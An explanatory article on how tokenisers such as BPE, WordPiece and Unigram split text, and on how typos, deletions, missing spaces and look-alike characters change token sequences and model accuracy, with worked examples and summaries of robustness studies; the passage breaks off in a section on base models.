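# Tokeniser design and character-level perturbation

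## How tokenisers split text, and what consistency means

A large language model produces text but computes on numbers, so its input first goes through a separate program called a tokeniser. The tokeniser splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens, and gives each one a number. Most tokens are subwords, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters.

A person who sees "recieve" in a message reads it as "receive". A tokeniser that has a single piece for the correct spelling will probably split the misspelling into two or three, so the model gets a different list of numbers. Typing errors, lookalike characters and deliberate respellings all have this effect. This matters to anyone who runs a translation service, a search box or a moderation filter (a classifier that decides whether a message may reach, or leave, the main model), because people expect such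 systems to treat messages that read the same in the same way.

### From characters to numbers

Unicode, the international standard for written characters, assigns each character a number, its code point. Latin "a" has the code point U+0061. Cyrillic "а", which looks the same on most screens, has U+0430. An encoding then turns code points into bytes, units with 256 possible values. Nearly all text on the web uses the encoding UTF-8; *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 98.5% of websites. UTF-8 uses one to four bytes per character. Unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation (the old ASCII set) take one byte each, Cyrillic letters take two and the letters of Hindi take three. If someone replaces a Latin "a" with its Cyrillic lookalike, one byte becomes two different ones, but the reader usually sees no difference. These lengths have no linguistic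 basis. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of the subject, describes bytes as just another fixed tokenisation scheme, and one that makes the same content much longer in some languages than in others.

The tokeniser groups characters or bytes into tokens. Each token has a number, its id, which selects a row of the model's embedding table. The table holds a learned vector for every vocabulary entry, and the model computes with these vectors. The id doesn't encode the token's spelling. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) lists the ids for several splits of "Hello World" under one vocabulary. Hell + o + world becomes 13586, 137, 255, while H + ello + world becomes 320, 7363, 255. The ids 13586 and 320 don't show that both tokens start with H, so the model has to learn any such relationship from training text.

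Two steps usually come before the split itself. Normalisation rewrites the text into a standard form, for instance by turning the full-width Latin letters of Japanese typing into ordinary ones. SentencePiece, the open-source tokeniser that Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, introduced, applies a Unicode standard form called NFKC by default. Its decoder therefore gives back the normalised text, which may differ from what the user typed:

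decode(encode(normalise(x))) = normalise(x)

If normalisation maps two characters to one, no later stage can tell them apart.

Pre-splitting cuts the text at spaces and punctuation, and the tokeniser then works inside each chunk. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes some consequences: under the usual rules, "New York" can never be one token, GPT-2's tokeniser always separates "we" from "'ll", and GPT-4's cuts long numbers into groups of three digits. A stray space inside a word therefore adds a symbol and also prevents later merges from joining the text on either side. SentencePiece can work without pre-splitting. It turns each space into a visible mark and handles it like any other character, which suits Japanese and Chinese because they don't put spaces between words. Spaces still affect the ids, since many modern tokenisers have one token for "hello" and another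 for "hello" with a space in front.

### Three algorithms

**Byte-pair encoding.** In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method, to split words. Training starts by splitting every word in a text into single characters plus an end-of-word mark. The algorithm counts all adjacent pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, records the merge, and repeats. After a preset number of merges, the vocabulary holds the original characters plus one new symbol per merge. To split a new word, the tokeniser breaks it into characters and applies the recorded merges in the order they were learned, until none fits.

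From a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", Sennrich and colleagues get four merges, in this order (• marks the end of a word):

1. r + • → r•
2. l + o → lo
3. lo + w → low
4. e + r• → er•

The word "lower" is not in the dictionary, but the merges assemble it into two pieces, low + er•. Swapping the o and the w gives "lwoer". The l and the o are no longer adjacent, so merges 2 and 3 cannot be applied, and the word splits into four pieces, l + w + o + er•, instead of two.

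BPE chooses merges by frequency alone, so its vocabulary depends on the training text. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokeniser trained on raw web pages may well have a single token for the typo "teh", while one trained on edited prose probably will not. BPE is still the most widely used tokenisation algorithm in modern language models, according to Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*.

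**WordPiece**, the tokeniser used by BERT, a language model Google published in 2018, finds the longest vocabulary piece that matches the start of a word, cuts it off, and repeats on the remainder. It ignores merge order. Pieces that continue a word carry the prefix ##, so "johanson" may become johan + ##son. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) notes that this procedure works with any subword vocabulary, however it was built.

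With greedy matching, a small edit can change how an entire word is split. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy vocabulary of six pieces: a, abcdx, ##b, ##c, ##cdy and ##dz. The word "abcdx" is one token. Changing its last letter to get "abcdz" means the long piece no longer matches, so the tokeniser falls back to a + ##b + ##c + ##dz, and even the first piece is different. If the last letter is deleted instead, the tokeniser matches a, b and c but has no piece for the final d. WordPiece then discards the partial result and replaces the entire word with a single unknown-token marker. Real vocabularies contain far more single letters, so an ordinary typo rarely makes a whole word unknown, but an unfamiliar symbol inside a familiar word can.

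**Unigram.** Kudo's algorithm attaches a probability p to every vocabulary piece and scores a whole segmentation by multiplying them:

P(t) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₘ)

The tokeniser returns the segmentation with the highest product. Suppose p(books) = 0.00001, p(book) = 0.002 and p(s) = 0.03. Then book + s scores 0.00006 and beats the single token, which a longest-match tokeniser would have taken without looking further. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

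Trying every segmentation would take far too long for a sentence, and dynamic programming avoids it. The program walks through the string from left to right and stores, for each position j, only the best score of any segmentation that ends there:

best(0) = 1, best(j) = max over i < j of best(i) × p(the piece from i + 1 to j)

When the program reaches the end, it traces the winning choices backwards. This procedure is called the Viterbi algorithm. Unlike BPE, which builds up its vocabulary by adding pieces, Unigram starts with a large pool of candidate pieces and removes some in each round. It estimates the pieces' probabilities, drops those whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the training text (a fifth of them per round, for example), and repeats until the vocabulary is small enough. It always keeps the single characters. In Kudo's translation experiments, BPE and Unigram scored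 about the same when each supplied one fixed split per sentence. Unigram also gives a probability for every alternative split, which plain BPE does not.

### Byte fallback

A vocabulary of reasonable size cannot include every Unicode character. For example, Altıntaş and colleagues note that the tokeniser of T5, a Google model from 2020, cannot represent curly braces. The common remedy is byte fallback, which most popular language models use, according to *Beyond Perplexity* (2026). The vocabulary includes one token for each of the 256 possible byte values, and the tokeniser encodes any missing character as its UTF-8 bytes, so it never needs an unknown-token marker.

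*Efficiency Measured in English* (Pramod, 2026) compares tokenisers with and without byte fallback on Odia, a script of eastern India. TinyLlama, a small model with byte fallback, has no Odia letters in its vocabulary. Its tokeniser produced 18.02 tokens per Odia word, against 1.34 per word in Latin script, and 93.6% of the Odia tokens were raw bytes. The tokeniser of multilingual BERT, which has no byte fallback, produced only 1.10 tokens per Odia word, but 87.9% of those tokens were the unknown marker. A model can in principle learn to read bytes, but it cannot recover a word from a marker that is the same for every unknown word. Fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word, therefore means little without the shares of unknown markers and fallback bytes.

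When a tokeniser has no token for a character, it spells the character out in bytes. Only single-byte tokens with values from 128 to 255 indicate this fallback, so counting all single-byte tokens overstates it. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that 18% of the tokens in English web text are single bytes under the tokeniser of Qwen3.8, a Chinese model, but most of these are ordinary digits and punctuation, which take one byte each. How often fallback happens depends more on which characters the vocabulary covers than on the language. In the Chinese samples, over 80% of the fallbacks came from rare characters in the basic Chinese block that had no token of their own.

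Fallback also affects the text around the missing character. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains that when a tokeniser runs BPE on characters, merges do not interact with fallback bytes, so the spelled-out character acts as a boundary. A look-alike missing from the vocabulary therefore splits a word much as a space would if it appears in the middle. Other tokenisers run BPE on bytes. They need no fallback, because the 256 bytes are their alphabet, but character boundaries do not constrain their merges. Firestone and colleagues give the example of a Sanskrit text whose first letter is three bytes long. OpenAI's cl100k_base tokeniser splits that letter into a two-byte token and a one-byte token, neither of which represents a character on its own. Firestone and colleagues also prove that a model with such tokens in its vocabulary can always generate sequences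 that are not valid text.

### One string, many tokenisations

Call the tokeniser's two directions enc and dec. Encoding takes a string x to a sequence of tokens, decoding joins tokens back into a string, and, normalisation aside, dec(enc(x)) = x. The reverse does not hold, because many token sequences decode to the same string. The set of all valid tokenisations of x is

T(x) = { t : dec(t) = x }

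The one member that the tokeniser actually returns, enc(x), is the canonical tokenisation. Every other member is non-canonical.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, use the word "revolution" and a vocabulary of the 26 single letters plus re, ol, ution and revolution. The canonical tokenisation is the single token revolution. The word can also be split into smaller tokens. "re" and "ol" can each be one token or two letters, "v" is always a single letter, and "ution" can be one token or five letters. These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 non-canonical tokenisations, or nine in total with the canonical one.

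Real vocabularies are larger, and the number of possible tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count 52 tokenisations of the word "Tokens" under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2. Six letters alone allow at most 32, so the extra ones presumably come from the space mark that this tokeniser puts in front of a word. The paper's abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenisations.

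Language models train almost entirely on canonical tokenisations and usually give them most of the probability, with occasional exceptions. For example, the tokeniser for Google's Gemma splits "tongueless" so that it ends in uel + ess, but the model gives tongue + less a slightly higher probability (0.518 against 0.474).

Someone who only types text into a system cannot choose a non-canonical split, because the tokeniser chooses how to split the text. But models sometimes generate such splits, and Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) point out in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that engineers create them by pruning or replacing a vocabulary after training. They also appear when a program encodes two parts of a text separately and joins the results. With the toy vocabulary, encoding "revol" and "ution" separately gives re + v + ol + ution, although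 the whole word would have been one token. Firestone and colleagues prove that decoding token sequences separately and joining the results always gives the same text as decoding the joined sequence, but that encoding pieces of text separately can give different tokens from encoding the whole text.

### Two kinds of consistency

The word "robustness" has two meanings in this literature. Steger and colleagues use it for a model that keeps its answer when the same string is split into different tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues use it for one that keeps its answer when the string itself changes, such as through a typo or a missing accent. They also use "canonical" differently. In *TokSuite*, a canonical question is one that nobody has altered. A result about one kind of robustness is weak evidence about the other, so the two need separate names and definitions.

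Let f(t) be the model's output for the token sequence t, let d measure how far apart two outputs are, and let ε be the largest acceptable difference.

*Segmentation invariance* means that for every tokenisation t in T(x),

d( f(t), f(enc(x)) ) ≤ ε

This is close to Ghosh and Jyothi's definition. They require that f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any two tokenisations of the same string, and use d(f(t₁), f(t₂)) as the error.

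*Edit robustness* compares two strings. Write e(x, x′) for the number of character edits (insertions, deletions, substitutions or swaps) that turn x into x′, and M(x) for what a reader takes x to mean. Then for every x′ with e(x, x′) ≤ k and M(x′) = M(x),

d( f(enc(x)), f(enc(x′)) ) ≤ ε

Researchers often measure this over a whole test set. Altıntaş and colleagues report the relative drop in accuracy, (A − A′)/A, where A is the accuracy on the unaltered questions and A′ is the accuracy on the altered ones.

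Segmentation invariance and robustness to edits do not imply each other. The model ByT5 has a vocabulary of the 256 bytes and three special entries, so every string has exactly one tokenisation and segmentation invariance holds trivially. A model with ByT5's tokeniser still lost 14% of its accuracy on English *TokSuite* questions with typos, scanning errors and similar noise. Conversely, a system that corrects all spelling before tokenising could be very robust to edits even if its model fails on non-canonical splits.

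A character edit tests both properties at once. Take "revolution" and the misspelling "revolutian", again with the toy vocabulary and longest match. The first is one token. The second comes out as re + v + ol + u + t + i + a + n, eight tokens. Between them lies a sequence that nobody typed, s = re + v + ol + u + t + i + o + n, which still spells the correct word. If d obeys the triangle inequality, then

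d( f(enc(x)), f(enc(x′)) ) ≤ d( f(enc(x)), f(s) ) + d( f(s), f(enc(x′)) )

The first term on the right compares two splits of the same string, so it measures segmentation invariance. The second measures the effect of changing a single letter while the rest of the split stays fixed. If both terms are small, the model must be stable under this typo. If the model fails, running it on s shows whether the failure begins with the new split or only with the wrong letter. The bound can be loose, because two large changes may cancel.

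### Edits that change the meaning

The definition of edit robustness needs the condition M(x′) = M(x) because changing one character can change what a sentence means. "The clinic is now open" and "The clinic is not open" differ by one substitution, and a system that gave the same answer for both would be wrong about one of them.

Dropping the condition would make the model useless. Suppose f had to give the same output for any two strings that differ by one edit. Then "now" would get the same output as "not", "not" the same as "hot", and "hot" the same as "hat". A series of single edits can turn any string into any other, so f would have to be constant. Allowing the output to change by a small amount ε per edit helps only a little, because the outputs for two strings k edits apart could then differ by at most kε, and short sentences with opposite meanings are often only a few edits apart.

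The target has to be stability wherever a reader sees the same meaning, and spelling alone does not determine where that is. Swapping two neighbouring letters turns "the" into "teh", which every reader corrects. The same swap turns "from" into "form", which is a slip in "a letter form my sister" but the intended word in "a letter form for visitors". Accents pose the same difficulty. Altıntaş and colleagues list é for è among the common errors of Italian writers. A reader will usually overlook that error, but dropping the accent turns è ("is") into e ("and").

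Token sequences are no better a guide to meaning than letters. "Now" and "not" are common enough that most English vocabularies have a single token for each, so the two clinic sentences probably differ by one token. The misspelling of "revolution" replaced one token with eight. Token-edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions between two sequences, is therefore probably eight times as large for the pair with the same meaning as for the pair with opposite meanings.

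A tokeniser's only input is the string, so it cannot evaluate M. For *TokSuite*, native speakers of each language wrote the altered versions by hand, and the claim that an altered question keeps its meaning rests on their judgement. A running system has no annotator to check each message, so the model, or a spelling corrector that uses context, has to work out the intended word from the rest of the sentence.

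## Tracing and measuring what a changed character does

Typing "doctro" for "doctor" swaps two neighbouring letters, and nearly every reader will still recognise the intended word. Working through small invented vocabularies by hand shows what the swap does inside a tokeniser.

### One typo, three tokenisers

Suppose a byte-pair encoder has learned the six merges in the first column below.

| Merge | doctor | doctro |
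|---|---|---|
| (start) | d o c t o r | d o c t r o |
| 1. o + r → or | d o c t or | no match |
| 2. d + o → do | do c t or | do c t r o |
| 3. c + t → ct | do ct or | do ct r o |
| 4. do + ct → doct | doct or | doct r o |
| 5. doct + or → doctor | doctor | no match |
| 6. r + o → ro | no match | doct ro |

The swap removes the neighbouring pair o, r, so merge 1 cannot apply, and neither can merge 5, which uses merge 1's output. Merges 2 to 4 still apply because they act on the first four letters, which the typo did not change. The output is doct + ro, and neither token has the id of doctor.

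A WordPiece tokeniser whose vocabulary contains doctor, doc, ##tor, ##tro and all individual letters keeps "doctor" whole, because it chooses the longest piece that matches the start of the word. For "doctro", it tries doctro, doctr and doct, finds none of them, and uses doc. The remaining letters match ##tro, so the output is doc + ##tro. If the vocabulary had no ##tro, those letters would become ##t + ##r + ##o.

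For Unigram, let the probabilities be 0.0001 for doctor, 0.01 for do, 0.002 for ct, 0.02 for or, 0.005 for ro, and 0.01 for each single letter. The table gives the Viterbi algorithm's best score at each position, with the last piece in brackets.

| Letters read | doctor | doctro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 (d) | 0.01 (d) |
| 2 | 0.01 (do) | 0.01 (do) |
| 3 | 0.0001 (c) | 0.0001 (c) |
| 4 | 0.00002 (ct) | 0.00002 (ct) |
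| 5 | 0.0000002 (o) | 0.0000002 (r) |
| 6 | 0.0001 (doctor) | 0.0000001 (ro) |

At the sixth letter of "doctor", the single token scores 0.0001, far more than do + ct + or, which scores 0.0000004. The typo "doctro" has no single token, and its best segmentation, do + ct + ro, scores a thousand times lower than the correct word.

Altıntaş and colleagues print the real splits of this same pair for eight tokenisers.

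| Tokeniser | doctor | doctro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-4o, Tekken (Mistral), Aya (Cohere) | doctor | doct + ro |
| Multilingual BERT | doctor | doc + ##tro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| Comma (trained on openly licensed text) | do + ctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

All three invented splits appear here. Llama 3.2 and GPT-2 both use BPE but split the typo differently because they learned different merges.

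The Comma row may overstate the effect of the typo. The ByT5 list in the original has a space between the two words, so Altıntaş and colleagues seem to have encoded "doctor doctro" as one string. In that string, "doctor" starts the text and "doctro" follows a space, and many tokenisers give the same word different tokens in those two positions.

### Substitutions, deletions, spaces and look-alikes

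The same vocabularies, with a few additions, can show what other edits do. The BPE tokeniser gets two further merges, t + h → th and th + e → the, plus byte fallback. WordPiece gets the piece "the" but no fallback.

| Edit | Typed text | BPE | WordPiece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, fifth letter | doctir | doct + i + r | doc + ##t + ##i + ##r |
| Substitution, first letter | soctor | s + o + ct + or | s + ##o + ##c + ##tor |
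| Deletion | docor | do + c + or | doc + ##o + ##r |
| Lost space | thedoctor | the + doctor | the + ##d + ##o + ##c + ##tor |
| Look-alike | dоctor, with a Cyrillic о in second place | d + 2 bytes + ct + or | unknown marker |

A substitution breaks every merge that used the old letter, so its effect depends on its position. With these merges, a wrong fifth letter leaves doct intact, while a wrong first letter leaves no piece longer than two letters. A deletion makes the text shorter but the token sequence longer. Here, the original six letters were one token, and the five left after the deletion become three tokens.

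When a space is lost, BPE can rebuild both words from the joined string, but WordPiece can't, because its piece doctor is only valid at the start of a word and the vocabulary has no ##doctor. Most real BPE tokenisers would still return a different token for "doctor", because it no longer has a space in front. Multilingual BERT, the only WordPiece tokeniser that Altıntaş and colleagues tested, lost 24% of its accuracy when spaces were removed from English questions. This was the largest loss, against an average of 17%.

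A perturbation can also move a space. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, swapping the space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") with the letter after it gives "güns ayısı". Multilingual BERT splits the original phrase into one token per word, but it splits the altered phrase into gün + ##s + ay + ##ısı. On its own, "ay" is the Turkish word for month.

The look-alike is the only edit in the table that a reader can't see, and its row assumes vocabularies without the Cyrillic letter. Readers also miss zero-width spaces, which have a code point but no width on the screen. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates edits meant to preserve meaning, includes them. Their effect depends on the tokeniser's first step. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, multilingual BERT's tokeniser removes or standardises them before splitting, ByT5 reads three extra bytes for each, and most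 of the other tokenisers have a token for them.

In English, the fourteen *TokSuite* models lost on average 11% of their accuracy when characters were replaced with look-alikes, 13% when characters were deleted, 15% with typos, 17% with missing spaces and 18% when neighbouring keys were hit by mistake. Because the edited versions of the 40 basic questions were written by hand, the number of edits per question probably varies between categories, so the order of the five figures means little.

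### Four measures

Numbers for a whole text need definitions. Let t and t′ be the token sequences of the clean and the altered text.

Token-edit distance divided by clean length is

D = lev(t, t′) / |t|

where lev is the token-edit distance and |t| is the number of tokens in the clean text. Dividing by the clean length makes texts of different lengths comparable. D can exceed 1 when the altered text has more tokens.

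The overlap of token sets, or Jaccard index, is

J = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

where S and S′ are the sets of distinct tokens in the two versions. It is 1 when both versions use the same tokens and 0 when they share none.

The change in fragmentation is the number of tokens per word after the edit minus the number before it.

These can be computed by placing the word in the sentence "The doctor is here" and assuming that each of the other three words is one token, which the typo doesn't change.

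| Change | D | J | Change in fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor → doct + ro | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 | +0.25 |
| doctor → do + ct + ro | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/7 = 0.43 | +0.50 |
| do + ctor → doc + tro | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0 |
| Typo, read as single bytes | 2/18 = 0.11 | 11/11 = 1.00 | 0 |
| "doctor" deleted | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0 |

Each measure misses part of the change. Fragmentation stays the same in the Comma split even though both tokens of the word are new. Jaccard overlap ignores order, so it doesn't detect the swap for a byte-level model. Token-edit distance detects both changes but counts every replaced token equally.

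The fourth measure looks at the model's output. After reading a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Call the distribution P for the clean text and Q for the altered one, and let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) ln( P(i)/M(i) ) + ½ Σ Q(i) ln( Q(i)/M(i) )

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when they have no token in common. Suppose that after "The doctor is" a model gives "here", "busy" and "broken" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that after "The doctro is" it gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Then M, the average of the two distributions, is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first sum is 0.072 and the second is 0.054, so the divergence, which is their average, is 0.063, about a tenth of the maximum. A model that fully recovered the intended word would score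 close to 0 however its tokeniser had split the typo.

The calculation needs the full probability distribution, but commercial interfaces usually return only the sampled text or a few of the highest probabilities. So in practice the measure can only be used on models whose weights are public.

### Character noise against dropped words

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) used two of these measures to test nine sentence-embedding models and eighteen language models. Sentence-embedding models turn a sentence into a vector so that similar sentences get nearby vectors. The language models came from nine families and had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. All the text was English.

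They added noise at thirteen rates ε between 0 and 0.5. Character noise has probability ε of replacing each character with a random one. Word dropout deletes each word with probability ε. Two other types imitate slips onto neighbouring keys and scanning errors such as "m" for "rn". The main score for the embedding models was how well the similarities between vectors matched human ratings of the same sentence pairs. For the language models it was 1 − JS.

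To each model's results they fitted the curve

q(ε)/q(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

where q is the score, k is the speed of the decline and 1 − A is the share that noise never removes. For the embedding models A came out at about 1, which leaves a plain exponential. Under word dropout k lay between 1.41 and 1.57 for all nine, so quality halves when almost half the words are gone. Under character noise k ranged from 5.68 to 8.70, and on those curves quality halves at about one wrong character in ten.

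The fitted curve is a rough guide at any single rate. At ε = 0.1 it implies that the embedding models keep 42–57% of their quality under character noise, but the measured range is 51–63%. For word dropout, Tao and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve, with (kε)^β in place of kε, and found β = 1.18. An exponent above 1 implies that quality falls slowly at first and then more steeply, although they take it to mean that the first few lost words do the most damage. Their own data fit the slower start. The models kept 88% of their quality at ε = 0.1. If every further 10% of lost words had removed the same share of what was left, they would have kept 68% at ε = 0.3, but they kept only 63–65%.

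At a rate of 10% the two kinds of noise look very unequal.

| At ε = 0.1 | Character noise | Word dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Token-edit distance ÷ clean length (five tokeniser families) | 0.66–0.86 | 0.09–0.11 |
| Quality kept on the similarity task (nine embedding models) | 51–63% | 87–89% |
| Quality kept in document search (same models, noise in the query) | 56–77% | 92–97% |
| Mean JS divergence (a panel of the language models) | 0.30 | 0.17 |

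Tao and colleagues conclude that a character edit disturbs the token sequence four to ten times as much as a word edit. Most of that gap arises because their table compares changing 10% of the characters with removing 10% of the words. A five-letter word stays intact only if none of its letters change, which has probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Character noise therefore damages about 41% of five-letter words and 47% of six-letter words like "doctor", while word dropout removes 10% of either. The table's ratios of token-edit distance run from about 6 to 10. Dividing them by 4.1 to adjust for the extra words affected leaves character noise roughly 1.5 to 2.4 times as disruptive per affected word.

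One of their experiments supports this reading. They kept the total amount of character noise fixed but changed whether it fell on scattered letters or on unbroken runs. The normalised token-edit distance was 0.73 with single letters but 0.36 with runs of twelve, because the runs affected far fewer words.

Tao and colleagues also report that one changed character alters 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one deleted word alters 1.0 to 1.7. The character figure is two or three times the word figure, a much smaller gap than the headline ratio. They don't explain how they counted, and the character figure is hard to reproduce from their distances. If 100 tokens of English hold about 450 characters, 10% noise makes 45 edits, and a distance of 72 tokens works out to 1.6 per edit. Several edits often land in the same word, where each adds little, so the higher figure may describe an isolated edit.

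The loss of quality needs the same correction. Character noise damages 10% of five-letter words at a rate of only 2.1%. On the fitted curves, the embedding models would keep 83–89% of their quality at that rate, compared with a measured 87–89% for word dropout at 10%. Nobody has measured the character-noise figure directly, but it suggests that one random wrong letter harms these models about as much as losing the entire word. A reader would hardly notice the wrong letter but would often need the missing word, so the models still do badly on the fairer comparison.

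The language models seem more robust to character noise. It changed about four times as many words as word dropout did, but produced less than twice the divergence. JS divergence flattens out as it nears its maximum, so these two figures can't be used to calculate the exact effect of each changed word.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, avoid the problem by setting the rate per word. They change one letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, in a chosen share of the words. With 10% of words altered, average accuracy over four question sets fell by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model and the edit. When letters were replaced with ones from neighbouring keys, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning switched on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Filler words such as "um" barely affected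 the open models' accuracy. Typos therefore reduce accuracy substantially even when the choice of unit doesn't inflate their rate, although Zhu and colleagues didn't include dropped words for comparison.

Tao and colleagues mainly studied whether different models decline in the same way, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across models divided by the mean). For the embedding models, it was 2.2% under word dropout and 14.2% under character noise. They attribute the wider spread to the tokenisers, which split the same misspelling differently, and report that it shrinks to 5.6% among the models that use MiniLM's tokeniser. But only two of the nine models are MiniLM models, and those two also share a design and a developer, so the tokeniser may not fully explain the smaller spread. An encoder that reads single characters provides better evidence. It kept 70% of its quality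 under character noise, compared with 49–55% for three subword encoders given the same training.

The contrast is weaker for the language models, at 2.0% against 4.8%, and it depends on the scale. Because JS can't exceed 0.69, 1 − JS never falls below 0.31, which makes the models look more alike. When Tao and colleagues divided each model's divergence by its own maximum level, the figures became 5.7% and 7.0%. Anyone who needs to know how a particular model handles typos should still measure that model, since results from another may not carry over.

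### Token distance and lost meaning

Token distance gets the order of harm wrong in the doctor example, as it does with the two clinic sentences. Deleting "doctor" scores 0.25 and misspelling it scores 0.50 or 0.75, although only the deletion stops a reader from knowing who is here.

Tao and colleagues found the same mismatch. At equal token-edit distance, word edits moved the sentence's vector about three times as far as character edits. This fits the estimate above that a typo does about the same harm as a deletion, even though the typo replaces two or three times as many tokens. Tao and colleagues therefore describe token distance as a strong intermediate cause of the damage but an incomplete measure of it.

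Zhu and colleagues ran a more controlled test on 500 school mathematics problems with Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They compared prompts containing typos with prompts padded to the same length with neutral words.

| Prompt | Tokens | Token overlap with clean prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 1.000 | 69.4% |
| Filler words | 63 | 0.990 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.990 | 66.2% |
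| Neighbouring-key slips | 62 | 0.920 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 0.921 | 68.2% |

The two kinds of typo disturbed the tokens equally, but one lowered the score by 5.2 points and the other by 1.2. Both results are uncertain. With 500 problems, a gap of four points between two independent samples is only a little larger than its standard error of three. In the study's main results, key slips lowered the same model's score by 18 points and swaps by 28, on the same kind of problem and at the same typo rate. Zhu and colleagues put more weight on a regression over 4,160 examples, in which the disturbance of the tokens predicted a switch from a right to a wrong answer better than any other single variable. They call this variable fragmentation, but in the table it always equals one minus the overlap, so it isn't the number of tokens per word. Token measures therefore seem somewhat useful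 for estimating risk across many inputs, but much less useful for any particular input.

Output measures can disagree too. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fed altered Wikipedia text to GPT-2. They measured how much the generated continuation changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the model.

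| GPT-2 | Change in generated text | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 0 | 3.92 |
| 30% of characters replaced | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| 30% of tokens replaced | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| 50% of characters replaced | 0.93 | 6.73 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.67 | 10.24 |

Replacing characters does more harm than replacing tokens by the first measure but less by the second. The rates again refer to different units, but that can't explain why the order reverses or why the log-likelihood improves when character noise rises from 30% to 50%.

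The average loss per token probably falls under heavy noise because the text breaks into smaller pieces. A token drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 has an average loss of at least ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8, however good the model is. Heavy character noise breaks the text into single letters and symbols, and a random choice among 60 to 90 of those has a loss of only between 4 and 5. As the noise grows, these tokens make up more of the text and lower the average. Judged by log-likelihood alone, GPT-2 would therefore seem to read the text better with half its characters wrong than with a third.

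## Checking how much meaning the model recovers

GPT-2's tokeniser splits "doctro" into doct + ro, but the layers after the embedding table may still recover the meaning of "doctor" from those pieces. Two tests check whether they do.

One test measures segmentation invariance by keeping the string fixed and varying how it is split into tokens. The experimenter bypasses the tokeniser and gives the model do + ct + or where it would normally get doctor. Every letter is correct, so any change in the answer comes from the split. A second test measures edit robustness by varying the spelling and using the same tokeniser throughout. Its result mixes two causes, because a typo changes the letters and usually the split as well.

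The results of the first test depend on how the experimenter picks the splits. Most studies draw them at random with equal probability, which makes the test harsher than it sounds. In the toy vocabulary used earlier, the eight non-canonical splits of "revolution" have 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9, 9 and 10 tokens. Half of all draws therefore break this ten-letter word into eight or more pieces.

### The same string, split differently

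In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the first test on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had learned to predict ordinary text (pretraining), then had further training on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning). The test used twenty English-language benchmarks, eleven multiple-choice and nine with short or free answers. Each question came in its canonical split, in a random finer split, and as single characters. The table gives the share of canonical performance that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

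| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The first row is remarkable because these models' training data had hardly ever included such input. But the percentages overstate how much meaning the weaker models recover, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo-2 fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 42% of its accuracy, but only about 14% of its margin over guessing. Qwen2.5 fell from 86.4% to 83.8% on the same questions. It did much worse on the Winograd set, where the model must work out which of two things a pronoun refers to. Its accuracy there dropped from 72.4% to 45.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

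A different split sometimes improves a model's score, which would not happen if the model were segmentation-invariant. Llama 3.1's tokeniser cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 + 000 + 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting the input into single characters also raised the score on matching code to its description, from 68.6% to 82.9%.

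### Why base models answer with nonsense

Base models, which have had only pretraining, can understand at least part of a request even when they seem to fail this test completely. Given a recipe request split into single characters, one wrote phrases like "haviin gauests at your hoome", but it was clearly responding to the request.

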